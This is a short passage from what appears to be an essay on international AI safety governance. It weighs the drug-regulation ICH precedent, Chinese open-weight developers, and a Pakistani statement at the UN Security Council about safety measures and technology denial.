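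The ICH precedent is somewhat encouraging, because the founders began writing common drug rules 27 years before China joined. But a Chinese developer that publishes its weights needs the democracies' approval less than a Chinese drug company does. Chinese officials could also dismiss the test results as an attack on a competitor, especially if American ministers again used them to celebrate American dominance. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".
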